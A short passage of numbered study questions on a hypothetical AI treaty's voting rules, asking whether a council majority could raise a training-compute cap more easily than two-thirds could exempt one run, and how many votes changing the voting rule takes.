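12. Is it easier to raise the cap than to exempt one training run? In the September treaty, an exemption takes two-thirds of the council, but a majority can raise the cap. The eight members who backed the developers in year 2 could not have exempted one large run, but they could have allowed everybody to train larger models.

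13. How many votes does it take to change the voting rule? If eight were enough, the two-thirds rule would end at the same cap as simple majority.
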